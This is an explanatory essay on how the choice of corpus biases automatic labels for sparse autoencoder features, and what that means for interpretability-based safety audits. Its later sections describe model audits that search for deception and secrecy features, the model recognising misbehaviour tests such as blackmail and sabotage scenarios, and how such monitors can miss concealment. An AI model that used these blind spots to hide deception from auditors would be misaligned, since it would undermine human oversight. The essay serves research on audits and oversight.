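# Sampling bias in the text used to label neural network features, and its effect on safety audits

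## How a feature gets its label from a corpus

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes from the numbers inside it. They often write feature labels, which are short descriptions in ordinary language of what makes an internal unit of a language model respond. To write a label, they run the model over a large collection of text, pull out the passages on which the unit responds, and describe what those passages share. Because the collection is a sample, it can bias the label. If it holds few or no passages of some kind, the label will tend to leave that kind out, even if the unit responds to it strongly. An auditor who uses the label to interpret the model's behaviour on such text is relying on a wrong description.

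### Activations, neurons and features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the network's layers revise one after another. A neuron is one unit in a layer, with one activation per token. The first attempts to label language models automatically described one neuron at a time. This was difficult because most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so no short description fits them.

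Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are a way round this. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few components out of many thousands. Let x be the list of activations at one token. For each component i, the encoder computes a strength

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x from those strengths:

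x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training sets the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants cᵢ and b so that x̂ is close to x, while a penalty on the strengths keeps most of them at zero. Each component is a feature, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. A feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token. One feature in the largest SAE fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its only identifier in the SAE is a number, 31164353. The researchers named it afterwards, based on the text on which it fired.

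### The labelling pipeline

An SAE usually has too many features for people to label them all by hand. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put the typical size at 16,384 to 262,144 features and note that manual inspection usually covers around a hundred. Language models therefore do most of the labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source pipeline for this that later projects have reused.

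"Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models" describes a method for labelling features automatically. The researchers first ran the model under study on a labelling corpus of 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, an open dataset for training language models. They processed the text in chunks of 256 tokens and recorded the features' activations. For each feature, they then picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature fires somewhere. Taking only the strongest examples tends to give a narrower label than sampling across the whole range of activations. A language model called the explainer received these excerpts, with the firing tokens between markers and their activations listed underneath, and wrote a label. The scorer, also a language model, then received the label and other excerpts and used the label to predict where the feature fires.

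The explainer is told to write a short description of what the examples have in common. It may ignore uninformative examples, and it may not list possible interpretations. These instructions make labels readable, but they also mean that a pattern present in only two or three of the 40 excerpts will probably go unmentioned.

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the steps with a real feature. It fired on excerpts such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer used these to write the label "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that such words often signal "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". The scorer then received the label with five further excerpts. It predicted that the feature would fire on "We needed to go back-to", on a phrase about the term "regression" and on "game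 species were driven", but not on a mention of a baritone or a clause about students. The label is plausible, but every excerpt in the illustration is ordinary prose. The word "return" is also a command in many programming languages, and neither the label nor the five-excerpt test shows whether the feature fires on it in code.

The test means little unless the scorer's excerpts differ from the ones the explainer received. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, about 500,000 tokens each, and has two language models test each other's labels. Some of the test excerpts activate a similar feature but not the one being labeled, which makes them harder to reject than random text. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that delphi, the software from Paulo and colleagues' project, drew the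 explainer's and scorer's excerpts with the same random seed, so the explainer had already received 10 of each feature's 50 test examples. Separating the two sets prevents this overlap, but both still come from the same corpus.

### Three ways to score a label

In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts an activation for every token from the label alone. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 when they have a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Researchers usually compute it on a mix of the most strongly activating excerpts and random ones, which saves money but gives the strongest examples far more weight than they have in the corpus.

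Detection scoring is an easier task. The scorer receives whole excerpts, some of which activate the feature, and classifies each as activating or not. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Both give yes-or-no answers, which are often summarized by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true cases accepted and the share of false cases rejected. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, has a fuzzing score called *eleuther_fuzz* that uses 100 activating excerpts, ten from each of ten bands of activation strength, and 100 non-activating ones. If the scorer accepts 90 of the activating excerpts and rejects 80 of the non-activating ones, the score is 0.85. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer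 ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 on either measure.

The three scores measure different things. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing but only 0.44 between simulation and detection. One of their labels, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the verbs when they were marked, but the description was too vague to pick out the sentences on which the feature fires when nothing was marked.

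A good score can also partly reflect how the test items were built. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in research. In most of the activating excerpts, the strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models used as scorers. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the few items that could reveal whether the scorers had used this shortcut showed no sign of it. The result therefore doesn't show that the labels are wrong, but it makes a score of 0.838 on those items weak evidence for them.

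### From GPT-2 neurons to public databases

The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), they ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title as the 2023 paper, covers 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of them had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In Chen's sample of 400 of these neurons, the mean simulation score is 0.160.

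In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether each neuron fires on all the text that its label describes, and only on that text. They found high error rates even among the most confident labels.

SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, and detection and fuzzing made it affordable to check the descriptions. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the open research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. Writing labels with the 2025 pipeline costs $200 per million features. Testing them costs more. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features, with 100 excerpts per feature and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B as scorer, costs $588 for detection and at least $3,600 for simulation. By October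 2026 Chen estimated that the same detection job would cost $58 with a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Running the subject model over more text also costs money, but the price of writing labels is no longer much of a reason to label an SAE from only one corpus.

Most people see these labels in a database. The largest public one seems to be Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature that shows its labels, scores and activating examples. In November 2026 the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. A typical page is the one for feature 6995 of an SAE on GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 labeled this feature "names identified as Billy at high activation levels". According to the page, the examples come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a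 collection of web pages, and the feature is active on 0.017% of tokens. If that percentage refers to the same prompts, the feature fired on about 535 of 3.1 million tokens, and the page's examples can only draw on those.

The explainer may work from much less. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method shows it 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the token with that activation, and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. The page for one feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, displays a passage about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the feature "con", and GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech". If the feature simply responds to the letters "con", the second label describes the passage and the kind of text that happened to be in the corpus, rather than the feature.

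*Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* says that users can try a feature on their own text because the maximum activating examples can be misleading. Many uses of the database skip that step. Kim and colleagues, for instance, took the activating examples for all 16,384 features in their study from Neuronpedia, along with two of the three sets of labels. Research that reuses this data therefore depends on the same choice of corpus. Similar labels now also appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models.

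### Four bodies of text

Any statement an auditor makes using a label depends on four different collections of text. The right-hand column uses the example of an audit of an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, with the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues labelled.

| Body of text | What depends on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | What the model has learned to represent | Meta's own training mix |
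| The SAE's training data | Which features the SAE separates out | RedPajama-v2 |
| The labelling corpus | Which examples the explainer and scorer receive | 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 |
| The audit population | Which text the conclusion is about | The agent's transcripts in use |

The first two corpora shape the features themselves. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, mapped 16,384 labelled features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs, and found that many were devoted to programming, which it attributed to the training data. The labelling corpus affects only what people believe about a feature, and they can replace the corpus without retraining anything.

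The second and third often coincide, as they do for the "Billy" feature and for the top examples that Templeton and colleagues display. They differed when Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B over their RedPajama sample, and on average 15% of the features in a layer never fired. On the Pile, an older mixed collection that more closely resembles that SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. A feature that never fires visibly lacks a label. But if the corpus contains only one of the kinds of text a feature responds to, the pipeline still produces a label, without marking it as partial.

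Labels sometimes still apply outside the corpus. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on pictures of the bridge. They learned this by testing pictures and could not have learned it from the text examples.

The audit population is the one that matters to an auditor, and it may look nothing like the other three. An agent's transcripts, for example, are full of tool calls, error messages and instructions from other software. The deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of input reaches the model in use, is often unknown. Atkinson and Feucht point out that any method that relies on activations requires choosing a dataset of inputs to generate them. A label summarizes a sample from that dataset, so it leaves out whatever the sample lacks. Rare text can be missing from the sample even when the corpus contains it. If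 1% of a feature's activating examples in the corpus come from agent transcripts, a random draw of 40 will include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

Held-out scoring does not correct sampling bias, because the scorer's excerpts come from the same corpus as the explainer's. When OpenAI published the original method in 2023, it warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the text they came from, since they "are simply describing a correlation".

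## How one corpus yields a confident but wrong label

Two years before OpenAI published that warning, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google ran into the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They tried to work out what single neurons respond to in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They found clear answers, but the answers changed when they switched to another collection of sentences.

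### Neuron 221 in BERT

BERT adds a special token at the start of every input, and researchers often use the final layer's activations at that token as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the summary's 768 numbers as a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they ran a corpus through the model and read the ten sentences on which its value was highest.

In text from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggests a label such as "song titles". In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences included several that began with a date, on subjects as different as a football stadium and the Battle of Britain. In online novels, they included descriptions of characters taking an object out of something, such as a walkie-talkie out of a coat. The model was the same each time,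 but anyone who had only one of these corpora would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

The full study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 from Quora, 58,645 from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from a random subset of Wikipedia and 198,085 from the novels. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. A set could be the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of all 768 neurons) or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not which kind of set it was.

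| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The low figure for random sentences suggests that the annotators mostly saw real similarities among the top sentences. But random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, and there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. A pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron encodes it. The patterns also differed between corpora. After grouping descriptions with the same meaning, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

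### Why one direction shows several patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three ways in which BERT could represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, whatever the starting point. If mathematics were a global concept, moving any sentence's activations along that direction would lead towards sentences about mathematics. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the concept becomes more common along it only in the region where one corpus's sentences lie. A local concept has no such direction. Sentences about it form a cluster, which can lie at the end of a direction unrelated to the concept.

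A label for all text is justified only if the direction represents a global concept. To see how common such directions are, the researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups and looked for tokens whose frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single corpus, between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce across four corpora, so BERT does seem to have some global directions, but most of the trends found in one corpus were absent from at least one of the others.

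The researchers trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier identified a sentence's corpus from its 768 numbers with high accuracy, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region of the space in each corpus. The second cause is local similarity. Neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so ten sentences from one small region will usually share something. To test this, the researchers measured how far the distances among a neuron's top sentences overlapped with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). The third cause is that annotators sometimes found patterns that others could not see.

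### The same problem in an image model

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar dependence in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used Network Dissection, which labels a neuron with the concept that best matches its activations in a "probe" dataset of annotated images. They labelled 123 neurons twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Sixty received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Others received similar labels, such as "plant" and "potted-plant" for neuron 9.

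For each of 32 concepts, the researchers also learned one direction in the network's activations from each dataset. Most of these directions identified their concept well within their own dataset, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was only 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels disagree because things appear at different rates in the two datasets. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They conclude that such explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. Their evidence on this point comes from one scene classifier. Network Dissection can also choose only from concepts that people have marked in the images, so some of the disagreement may come from the datasets' vocabularies. A language model that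 writes labels has no fixed list of concepts, but it can still describe only what is in its examples.

### How far this carries over to sparse autoencoders

Neither study used SAEs, and the percentages from BERT probably don't apply to SAE features. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so its top ten sentences are the extreme end of a continuous range. An SAE feature is zero on almost all tokens, which leaves a definite set of firings to describe. It also has an activation for each token, while Bolukbasi and colleagues used one summary per sentence. Their sample was small, with five to eight neuron sets per corpus, all from the final layer. They looked at layers 2 and 7 only informally, though they believe the illusion occurs there too.

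Still, a readable pattern is weak evidence for SAE features as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some of their parts at or near random starting values. The labels of these SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This closely resembles the result for random directions in BERT, but the remaining parts of each SAE still learned from data, so its features may well fire on something coherent that the label describes correctly.

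Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models, after replacing the learned weights with random numbers. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained model. The features of the randomised models tended to fire on one token or a few, so a label that named those tokens could be quite accurate. When the researchers instead gave every occurrence of a token fresh random noise, scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore reflect regularities in the text, but the model need not have learned those regularities.

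### Kinds of text that the corpus lacks

A corpus can mislead an explainer in several ways, which call for different remedies. In the simplest case, a kind of text is missing from the corpus, or is so rare that the explainer sees no examples of it. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, point out that the dataset's diversity limits every method that interprets neurons from dataset examples.

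Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found what look like real cases in the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's examples for these SAEs come from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each. Neuronpedia had 45 examples for feature 1830 in layer 18, most of them centred on the English word "the". The researchers then gave the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. Twenty-two tokens activated the feature, including "inthe", "Nel" and "Nella" (the last two are Italian for "in the"), and none of them appeared in the 45 examples. For another feature, the strongest token in a similar scan was "endforeach", a programming keyword that was also missing from the stored examples. Liu and colleagues note that these tokens may occur in the underlying corpus, so the fault could lie in how the examples were selected. Either way, an explainer that received only those examples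 would miss the tokens.

A label can also be too broad, covering text on which the feature does not fire. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert between the two without changing a word. Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on a sentence's English version and on a Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic. In layer 53, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases but on 30.1% of the Serbian versions. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" did not fire on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about a Polish skier.

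The method partly explains the size of that gap. Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian, and recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired earlier counted as a miss. The comparison between the two alphabets is fairer, because neither was used to select the features. The features missed 34.6% of the Cyrillic versions and 25.6% of the Latin ones. In a manual check of some failed features, the labels mostly fitted the top examples.

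Two measures distinguish these errors. Label precision is the share of texts activating a feature that fit its label. Feature sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. A label about "the" would have low precision for feature 1830 in Italian text. The label "Olympic athletes" may have high precision while its feature has low sensitivity in Serbian text.

### Traits that always occur together

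A corpus can contain plenty of relevant text and still leave the explainer unable to tell which part of it matters. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. When Erogullari and colleagues trained one direction for "beard" and another for "necktie", the two were nearly the same. Steering an image generator towards neckties also added facial hair.

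Methods differ in how much correlation between concepts they can tolerate. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), one type of SAE and simple classifiers trained on a network's activations identified concepts reliably until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed 0.5, after which their performance declined. Another type of SAE worked even when the correlation was complete.

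But a better SAE does not solve the problem for labels. Suppose a feature responds only to the deletion of records, and every deletion in the corpus is part of a story about a cover-up. The explainer has no example of a deletion without a cover-up, or of a cover-up without a deletion, so "covering up a crime" fits the examples as well as "deleting records" does. It may well produce the first label, since the passages are about crime.

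### The strongest examples and the outliers

Even a corpus that contains the right text can yield a poor label if the explainer receives only the top few examples. If a feature fires more strongly on one kind of text than on another, the first kind can fill the whole list, even when the second is more common. Pooling several corpora doesn't necessarily help. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of its ten highest activations in one corpus with the range in another. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the top ten from the two corpora combined would all have come from one corpus.

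The list of sentences used to label a feature can also be very short. Van der Ben and colleagues, who study how such choices affect label scores, take the ten highest-activating sentences for each feature but require only one. Some of their labels therefore rest on fewer than ten sentences, and the finished label doesn't show how many were used.

A few unusual texts can also appear in the top-ten lists for many units. In the Quora corpus, one oddly punctuated question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons. The 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that several neurons seemed to respond to nested quotation marks only because the same sentences kept appearing in their lists. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences,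 so outliers were not its main cause.

### Causes outside the excerpt

An activation can depend on words that came much earlier, and the explainer may never receive them. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline, which uses 32-token excerpts, to do badly on features that depend on longer passages, and they leave those features for future work. Longer excerpts would mean either fewer examples or a more expensive explainer.

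Liu and colleagues tested feature 3450 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B on 255,994 tokens, one at a time, and none activated it. When they put "Despite" before each token, 39 activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". An explainer given only those 39 tokens, without "Despite", would probably write a label about good qualities and miss the context that activates the feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, also ask whether automatic labels hide how much a feature depends on its context.

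This matters particularly for agents. An instruction thousands of tokens earlier may determine whether deleting a file is routine or hides evidence, and a 32-token excerpt around the deletion could look the same in both cases.

### Readers who find patterns in noise

Some labels describe a pattern that is not there. In the BERT study, the six annotators differed widely in how readily they found patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

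Language models can make the same mistake, and the usual scores don't reliably catch it. Kim and colleagues had three experts sort features of Gemma 2 9B into categories, including one for features whose examples share no coherent pattern. They then tried a rule that used only automatic measures such as label scores. The rule identified only 10% of the patternless features, while the experts identified between 67% and 87%. It classified another 58% as well explained. One of the researchers decided the correct answers after reading a language model's reasons, so those answers are also a judgement.

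A suggested label also changes what people see. One expert saw no concept in the examples for feature 582 until the software offered the phrase "careful examination of records", which the explainers had agreed on. The expert then rechecked the examples, found several that didn't fit, and rejected the explanation, but someone in more of a hurry might have accepted it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

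To see how large the resulting error can be, suppose a feature fires on 90% of passages about hiding evidence, on 90% of routine steps in which software deletes files it no longer needs, and, for simplicity, on nothing else. Perhaps it responds to the removal of traces, which both involve.

The labelling corpus consists of 1,000,000 excerpts from the web. In this corpus, 1,000 excerpts are about hiding evidence and 10 are clean-up steps. The feature fires on 900 of the first and 9 of the second, so it has 909 activating examples. If the explainer receives ten of them at random, the probability that none is a clean-up step is

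(900/909)¹⁰ ≈ 0.905.

Nine times out of ten, every example is about hiding evidence, so the explainer writes the label "hiding evidence". When the examples include a clean-up step, it is usually the only one, and the explainer may treat it as uninformative. On the web corpus, the label's precision is 900/909, or 99%.

Now an auditor uses the label on 100,000 segments of an agent's transcripts. They contain 10 real cases of concealment and 2,000 clean-up steps.

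| | Web corpus | Agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Total excerpts or segments | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Hiding evidence | 1,000 | 10 |
| Routine clean-up | 10 | 2,000 |
| Firings on hiding evidence | 900 | 9 |
| Firings on routine clean-up | 9 | 1,800 |
| Precision of the label "hiding evidence" | 99% | 0.5% |

The feature fires 1,809 times in the transcripts, and only 9 of those firings have anything to do with hiding evidence. Its sensitivity is 90% in both populations, and neither the model nor the SAE has changed. What has changed is the base rate, meaning how common each kind of text is. Let s be the share of concealment passages on which the feature fires and r the share of clean-up steps, and let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of each in the population. Then

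precision = sN₁ / (sN₁ + rN₂).

Here s and r are both 0.9, so they cancel, and precision depends only on the ratio of N₁ to N₂. That ratio is 100 to 1 on the web and 1 to 200 in the transcripts, a 20,000-fold change. The auditor could not learn the ratio in the transcripts by studying the feature on web text alone.

### Why a held-out score does not reveal the error

Suppose that the auditor tests the label on held-out excerpts from the web corpus, and that the scorer is perfect, so that it accepts an excerpt exactly when the excerpt is about hiding evidence. It accepts 900 of the 909 activating excerpts, or 99.0%. The feature does not fire on the remaining 999,091 excerpts, of which 100 are about hiding evidence, so the scorer correctly rejects 99.99% of them. The balanced accuracy is

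(0.990 + 0.9999) / 2 ≈ 0.995.

The correct label, "hiding evidence or routine file clean-up", would score almost exactly 1, so the right and wrong labels differ by only about 0.005. In a test with 100 activating excerpts, that is one wrong answer. Real scorers, such as those in Chen's GPT-2 sample, make far more mistakes, so one more would go unnoticed.

More web text would not help much either. A corpus ten times as large would contain about 9,000 firings on hiding evidence and 90 on clean-up steps, so ten random examples would be just as likely to include no clean-up steps. Resampling has the same limitation. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures the stability of labels with a bootstrap, which draws many new datasets from existing data with replacement. This can expose a label that depends on which examples happened to be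 drawn. But in datasets drawn from the web corpus, clean-up steps would still make up about 1% of the firings, and most of the resulting labels would agree.

The score changes only when the test excerpts come from a different corpus. On the agent's transcripts, the same perfect scorer would accept just 9 of the 1,809 activating segments, and the balanced accuracy of the label "hiding evidence" would drop from 0.995 to 0.50, no better than guessing.

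## What a wrong label does to a safety audit

The damage done by the label "hiding evidence" depends on how an auditor uses it. Auditors search lists of labels for worrying words, flag transcripts on which a chosen feature fires, and explain a model's actions by naming the features active at the time. A wrong label can cause them to miss a relevant feature in the search, raise many false alarms when flagging transcripts, or explain an action incorrectly.

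### Searching, flagging and explaining

An SAE for a large model can have more than a million features, so an auditor who is interested in deception will usually start by searching the labels. The search fails if the relevant feature has a label about something else, which can happen even when the label is accurate for the audit population. Suppose the explainer had received examples from the agent's transcripts instead of the web. The invented feature fires 1,809 times in those transcripts, 1,800 of them on routine clean-up, so the explainer would probably write "routine file clean-up". That label has a precision of 99.5% in the transcripts, but an auditor who searches for "conceal" or "evidence" won't find the feature, although it fires on nine of the ten real cases of concealment.

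With the web label, the auditor does find the feature, but flagging every segment on which it fires produces 200 false alarms for each real case. Reading all 1,809 flagged segments takes about 150 hours at five minutes each. If the auditor reads a random 50 instead, there is a 78% chance that none contains concealment, and the auditor may conclude that the agent never hides anything. Flagging whole transcripts narrows the search even less. If each transcript has 100 segments and the firings are scattered at random, about 84% of transcripts contain at least one firing.

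An explanation needs more evidence than a flag. Suppose the feature fires while the agent deletes a file, and the auditor writes that the agent deleted it to hide evidence. This explanation assumes that the label fits this passage, but the label fits only 0.5% of the feature's firings in the transcripts. It also assumes that the feature influenced the action, which could be false even if the label were perfect, because a feature can fire without affecting what the model does next.

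### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They compared an early snapshot with the final model and ranked features by how much their average activation per token had risen. They did this separately for several sets of text, including four sets of scenarios that test whether the model will misbehave.

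A language model wrote most of the labels, and people replaced some of them. The card has six top-ten lists, and 13 of the 60 places have a label written by a person. Only five different labels fill those 13 places, all of them in the lists for the misbehaviour tests. The table gives their ranks.

| Label written by a person | Synthetic Honeypots | Blackmail | Research Sabotage | Financial Crimes |
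|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Sexual/NSFW roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

Anthropic interpreted the rise of features about fake and fictional content as evidence that the model increasingly recognised the scenarios as artificial. The researchers had looked at the passages that activate each feature and the output tokens it promotes. For example, the feature "Fake or suspicious content" promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Promoted tokens come from the model's weights and don't depend on a labelling corpus, so they give the feature's name some independent support.

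The passages that illustrate the main features come from an open-source dataset. The card's section on internals doesn't name the dataset or specify whether the automatic labels also came from it. The misbehaviour tests contain long prompts with emails and instructions for using tools, and such text may be rare in the dataset.

This makes the top entry for Financial Crimes hard to interpret. The feature that rose most on that test is labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", which has no obvious connection to financial crime. A person chose the label, presumably after seeing examples, so it probably describes those examples well. But the feature may respond to roleplay in general, and the strongest examples in the corpus may just happen to be sexual. In that case, its rise would fit Anthropic's view that the model came to treat the scenarios as staged.

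The feature's rank could have other explanations. The ranking uses average activation, so a small increase across many tokens can put a feature at the top, even if its label describes only the passages on which it fires strongly. The averages for this test also include the model's own responses, so a feature can rise because the final model writes differently from the early snapshot. Running both snapshots on identical text would separate these possibilities, as would reading the passages on which the feature rose most. Anthropic did not include this feature among the ten SAE features it chose for its later experiments.

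None of this shows that the label is wrong. An auditor who took the label literally would report sexual content in a test about money. If the auditor instead dismissed it as an obvious mistake, they would ignore the largest increase on the list.

### What the absence of deception features can show

Anthropic also reported that its analysis of changing features "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features", but called the experiments "far from airtight" and said the absence of evidence did not rule out strategic deception. That caution is justified, because several steps have to succeed before anyone notices a deception feature.

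The SAE must first have learned such a feature. The feature's activation must then have risen during post-training, because one that was equally active in both snapshots would not appear among the largest changes. The increase must also survive averaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secrecy feature rises from 0 to 8 on 5 tokens of a 2,000-token transcript, while a formatting feature rises by 0.1 on 1,000 tokens. The average increases are

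5 × 8 / 2,000 = 0.02 and 1,000 × 0.1 / 2,000 = 0.05.

The formatting feature ranks higher, although the secrecy feature changed far more where it mattered. The real lists also include several formatting features, such as "Colons after JSON field names in schemas".

The label matters only once a feature has made the top ten. An auditor would then have to recognise a deception feature from its name and examples. One entry for Financial Crimes is "Japanese characters and specific English words", from which an auditor can learn very little about what the feature does in that test. The feature numbers in the card run past a million, so the top-ten lists cover a tiny part of the SAE.

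Anthropic also had evidence about deception from the model's behaviour, as well as from labels. When its researchers suppressed features and other directions linked to recognising tests, the model's most common failure was to go along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, rather than pursue harmful goals of its own. This gives the company's view some support, at least in the scenarios it tried.

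Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the comparison of snapshots. This time the researchers inspected the most changed features by hand and found no "particularly concerning patterns". Manual inspection corrects some of the automatic explainer's mistakes, but people who read examples from the wrong corpus can reach the same wrong label. The section on this comparison doesn't name the source of its examples either.

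The Opus 4.6 card also shows why counts of a feature's firings need to come with the label's precision, the share of firings it describes correctly. Anthropic estimates that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes "in a non-spurious context". The researchers therefore excluded some firings as spurious, but the card does not say how often the feature fired in total. The label was right about 83% of the time if the feature fired in 0.6% of episodes, but only 10% of the time if it fired in 5%.

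### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic was using features to search training transcripts at scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a process that depends less on label search and includes several checks against false alarms.

The researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). For each concept, an automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ in whether the concept is present. The researchers used these pairs to identify features, and added others they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

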